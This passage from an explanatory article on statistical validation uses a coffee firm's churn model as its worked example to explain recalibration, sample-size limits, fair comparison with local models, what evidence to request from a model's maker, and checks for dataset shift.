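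The firm can correct this by adding the same number, called an intercept shift, to every prediction on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is −1.73 for the average prediction of 15% and −2.20 for the actual rate of 10%. The difference, about −0.46, is a first estimate of the shift. Because the predictions are spread out, that shift lowers the expected number of departures only to 42, so software searches for the exact value, which here is −0.53.

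The three probabilities then become 3.0%, 9.5% and 28.3%, or 6.0, 11.3 and 22.6 expected departures. The AUROC stays the same, but decisions may change. If a retention offer pays for itself only when the risk is above 12%, the firm would send 200 offers using the uncorrected model and 80 using the corrected one.

The shift is an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.18. With 100 customers and ten leavers, the standard error would be 0.35, enough to change the odds by a third or more in either direction even if the model needed no correction. Ebrahim (2026) measured this effect in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, using a simulation where the true risks were known. In one setting with a 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5's predictions missed the true risk by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Recalibration on 100 local patients raised the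 error to 3.5 points. Recalibration on 500 usually left the error about the same or lowered it slightly, and on real clinical data it largely corrected the error caused by a changed event rate. The coffee firm, with 400 customers and a large error in level, is closer to the 500-patient case.

Sometimes the slope needs adjusting too. The firm fits

corrected log-odds = α + β × model's log-odds,

where β is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the model's predictions are too extreme, often because it overfitted its training data. In the table, the slope is about 0.97, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.3, so there is no reason to change it. Had 10, 13 and 17 customers left instead of 6, 12 and 22, the slope would have been 0.64, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.96. An intercept shift alone would then have predicted too few departures in the lowest group and too many in the highest.

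A firm with so few events should rarely re-estimate the weight of every fact. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) applied a score built on 2015 survey answers to four later American surveys. They updated it using 250 records from each survey, which typically included 19 to 27 reported attempts. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, shifting the intercept gave better predictions than refitting the model, which lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. In 2021, when the score was already well calibrated, updating it on small samples mainly added noise.

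Statisticians also use a "closed testing procedure" to choose between no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full refit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes this procedure, which accepts a more complex update only if it fits significantly better. But *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that the procedure never beat plain recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

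The firm can't judge the corrected model on the same 400 customers, because the correction makes the expected number of departures among them equal the actual number. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore calls for a check on new data.

### Published sample sizes, and what to do below them

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, but the coffee firm has 40.

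Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, show that even those numbers can leave wide intervals. Their example is a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, in a population where 22% of people have one.

| Events | People | Width of interval for AUROC | For calibration slope | For observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 461 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
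| 200 | 922 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Narrowing the interval for the slope to 0.2 would take 531 events. The number needed depends on the model and the setting, so Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise calculating it for each case. They also show why a small firm shouldn't read much into a calibration curve, which plots actual against predicted risk. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the curves showed actual risks anywhere from 0 to about 30%.

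A firm below these numbers can still find serious faults. Before looking at the results, it should work out how wide its intervals will be and decide which questions its data can answer. With forty departures, it can tell that a model's average prediction is off by a third or that its ranking is close to guessing, but not that the model is well calibrated at every level of risk.

The firm can also keep testing as it gains customers, provided it stores each prediction before the outcome is known. With 1,000 customers, 100 of whom have left, the standard error of the AUROC falls to 0.029. Several small firms that use the same model could reach that sample size sooner by combining their test results. Meanwhile, the firm can use the model for decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as whom to phone.

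### A fair contest with a local model

A borrowed model should have to beat a simple local one. For the coffee firm, that could be a logistic regression that shrinks its weights towards zero and uses three or four facts the manager picked before seeing any results. An even simpler comparison is to rank customers by their number of complaints.

The firm should test all the models with the same cross-validation. With five groups of 80 customers, the local model learns from four groups in each round, which together contain 32 leavers. The firm adjusts the borrowed model's intercept on the same four groups and gives them to a tabular foundation model as its labelled rows.

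The firm also has to make every other choice within the four training groups, including which facts to use and how much to shrink the weights. Otherwise it may choose a version that scored well by luck, and the reported score will tend to be too high. Suppose the firm tries 20 equally good versions of a model and reports the best test score. If each score has a standard error of 0.046 and any two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best score will be about 0.04 too high on average, which is more than the 0.03 gap the firm was trying to judge.

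Cross-validation mixes older and newer customers, so the firm should also test on a later period. It could train on the first 300 customers to join, using only outcomes known when the later customers joined, and test on the last 100. With ten leavers among those 100, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.09, so this test can detect only a large drop in ranking accuracy. The firm also needs to check whether predicted risks are too high or too low on average, because this can change while the ranking stays accurate. In the surveys that Ma and colleagues studied, the AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 for eight years, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys.

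### What to ask the model's maker

The maker has records from many organisations, so it should be able to supply better evidence than the firm's 40 departures. The most useful results come from leave-one-organisation-out testing, in which the maker trains the model on every organisation except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this until each has been left out. Every score then comes from an organisation that, like the coffee firm, was not in the model's training data.

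The firm should ask for the score at each organisation, not only the average. Suppose one model's AUROCs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and another's average 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one organisation in seven would get less than 0.70 from the second model, and almost none would from the first. A firm that will use only one model may therefore prefer the first, despite its lower average.

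The firm can also combine its own test result with the scores from other firms. Suppose that the true AUROCs at 30 similar firms average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05 after subtracting the variation due to chance. The firm's own result was 0.75, with a standard error of 0.046. Partial pooling gives that result a weight of 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.046²), or 0.54. The best estimate is then 0.77, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.84. This works only if the firm resembles the other 30, so it should ask for results from organisations of its own size and trade.

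The firm needs to know exactly how the model's maker defined the outcome, since firms count lost customers differently. When the maker tests the model on an organisation left out of training, it should also report how well a model trained only on that organisation's data does there, for comparison.

Many makers may have no results from organisations that supplied no training data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict when intensive care patients would get worse. Only 84 of them (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, although the share rose from 7% of studies in 2018 to 24% in 2022. Two American databases featured in 83% of those 84 studies, so many of the tests give little evidence of how the models would perform at hospitals elsewhere.

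AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospital, and more than 0.05 lower in about half of the studies. In 5.5% of studies it was more than 0.05 higher, probably because the patients there were easier to rank. The average fall is smaller than the coffee firm's standard error of 0.046, so the firm's test would usually fail to detect it.

The real loss may be larger than the review's average. Researchers may be more likely to publish an outside test when the model passes it, and AUROC can miss practical failures. The review cites a 2019 contest to predict sepsis in which AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. But the predictions there scored worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

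### Checking for unfamiliar customers

Before it has any outcomes, the firm can check whether its customers resemble those in the training data. It asks the maker for the typical range of each fact and the share of missing values, then looks for customers outside those ranges. Some will fall outside even if nothing is wrong. If each range covers 98% of the maker's customers and the ten facts are independent, about 18% of the maker's own customers fall outside at least one range. If 45% of the coffee firm's customers do, the model will often be predicting for kinds of people who were rare in its training data. The firm could leave those customers out or ask the maker for results on similar ones.

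This check can't detect concept shift, in which the same facts lead to different outcomes, as with albumin at Dresden and Boston. Ma and colleagues found that concept shift and a change in the mix of cases can also move the outcome rate in opposite directions. Changes in students' answers between 2015 and 2017 should have raised the average risk by 0.4 percentage points, but the share reporting a suicide attempt fell by 1.2 points, so a check on the answers alone would have wrongly suggested a rise.

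The firm has to compare predicted and actual departures within groups to find such cases. Suppose that after the level correction the model predicts 24 departures among the 160 customers who received discounts and 16 among the other 240, but 12 and 28 actually leave. The predicted total of 40 is right, but the ratios of observed to expected departures are 0.50 (interval 0.29 to 0.86) and 1.75 (1.24 to 2.48). The firm should choose one or two such groups in advance, because checking all ten facts would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

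A single change to the intercept or slope can't fix this, because two customers with the same prediction need different corrections. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that researchers may have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors. The coffee firm has 40 departures, so it could start by estimating just two numbers, an intercept for each group, and then check the result on its next customers.
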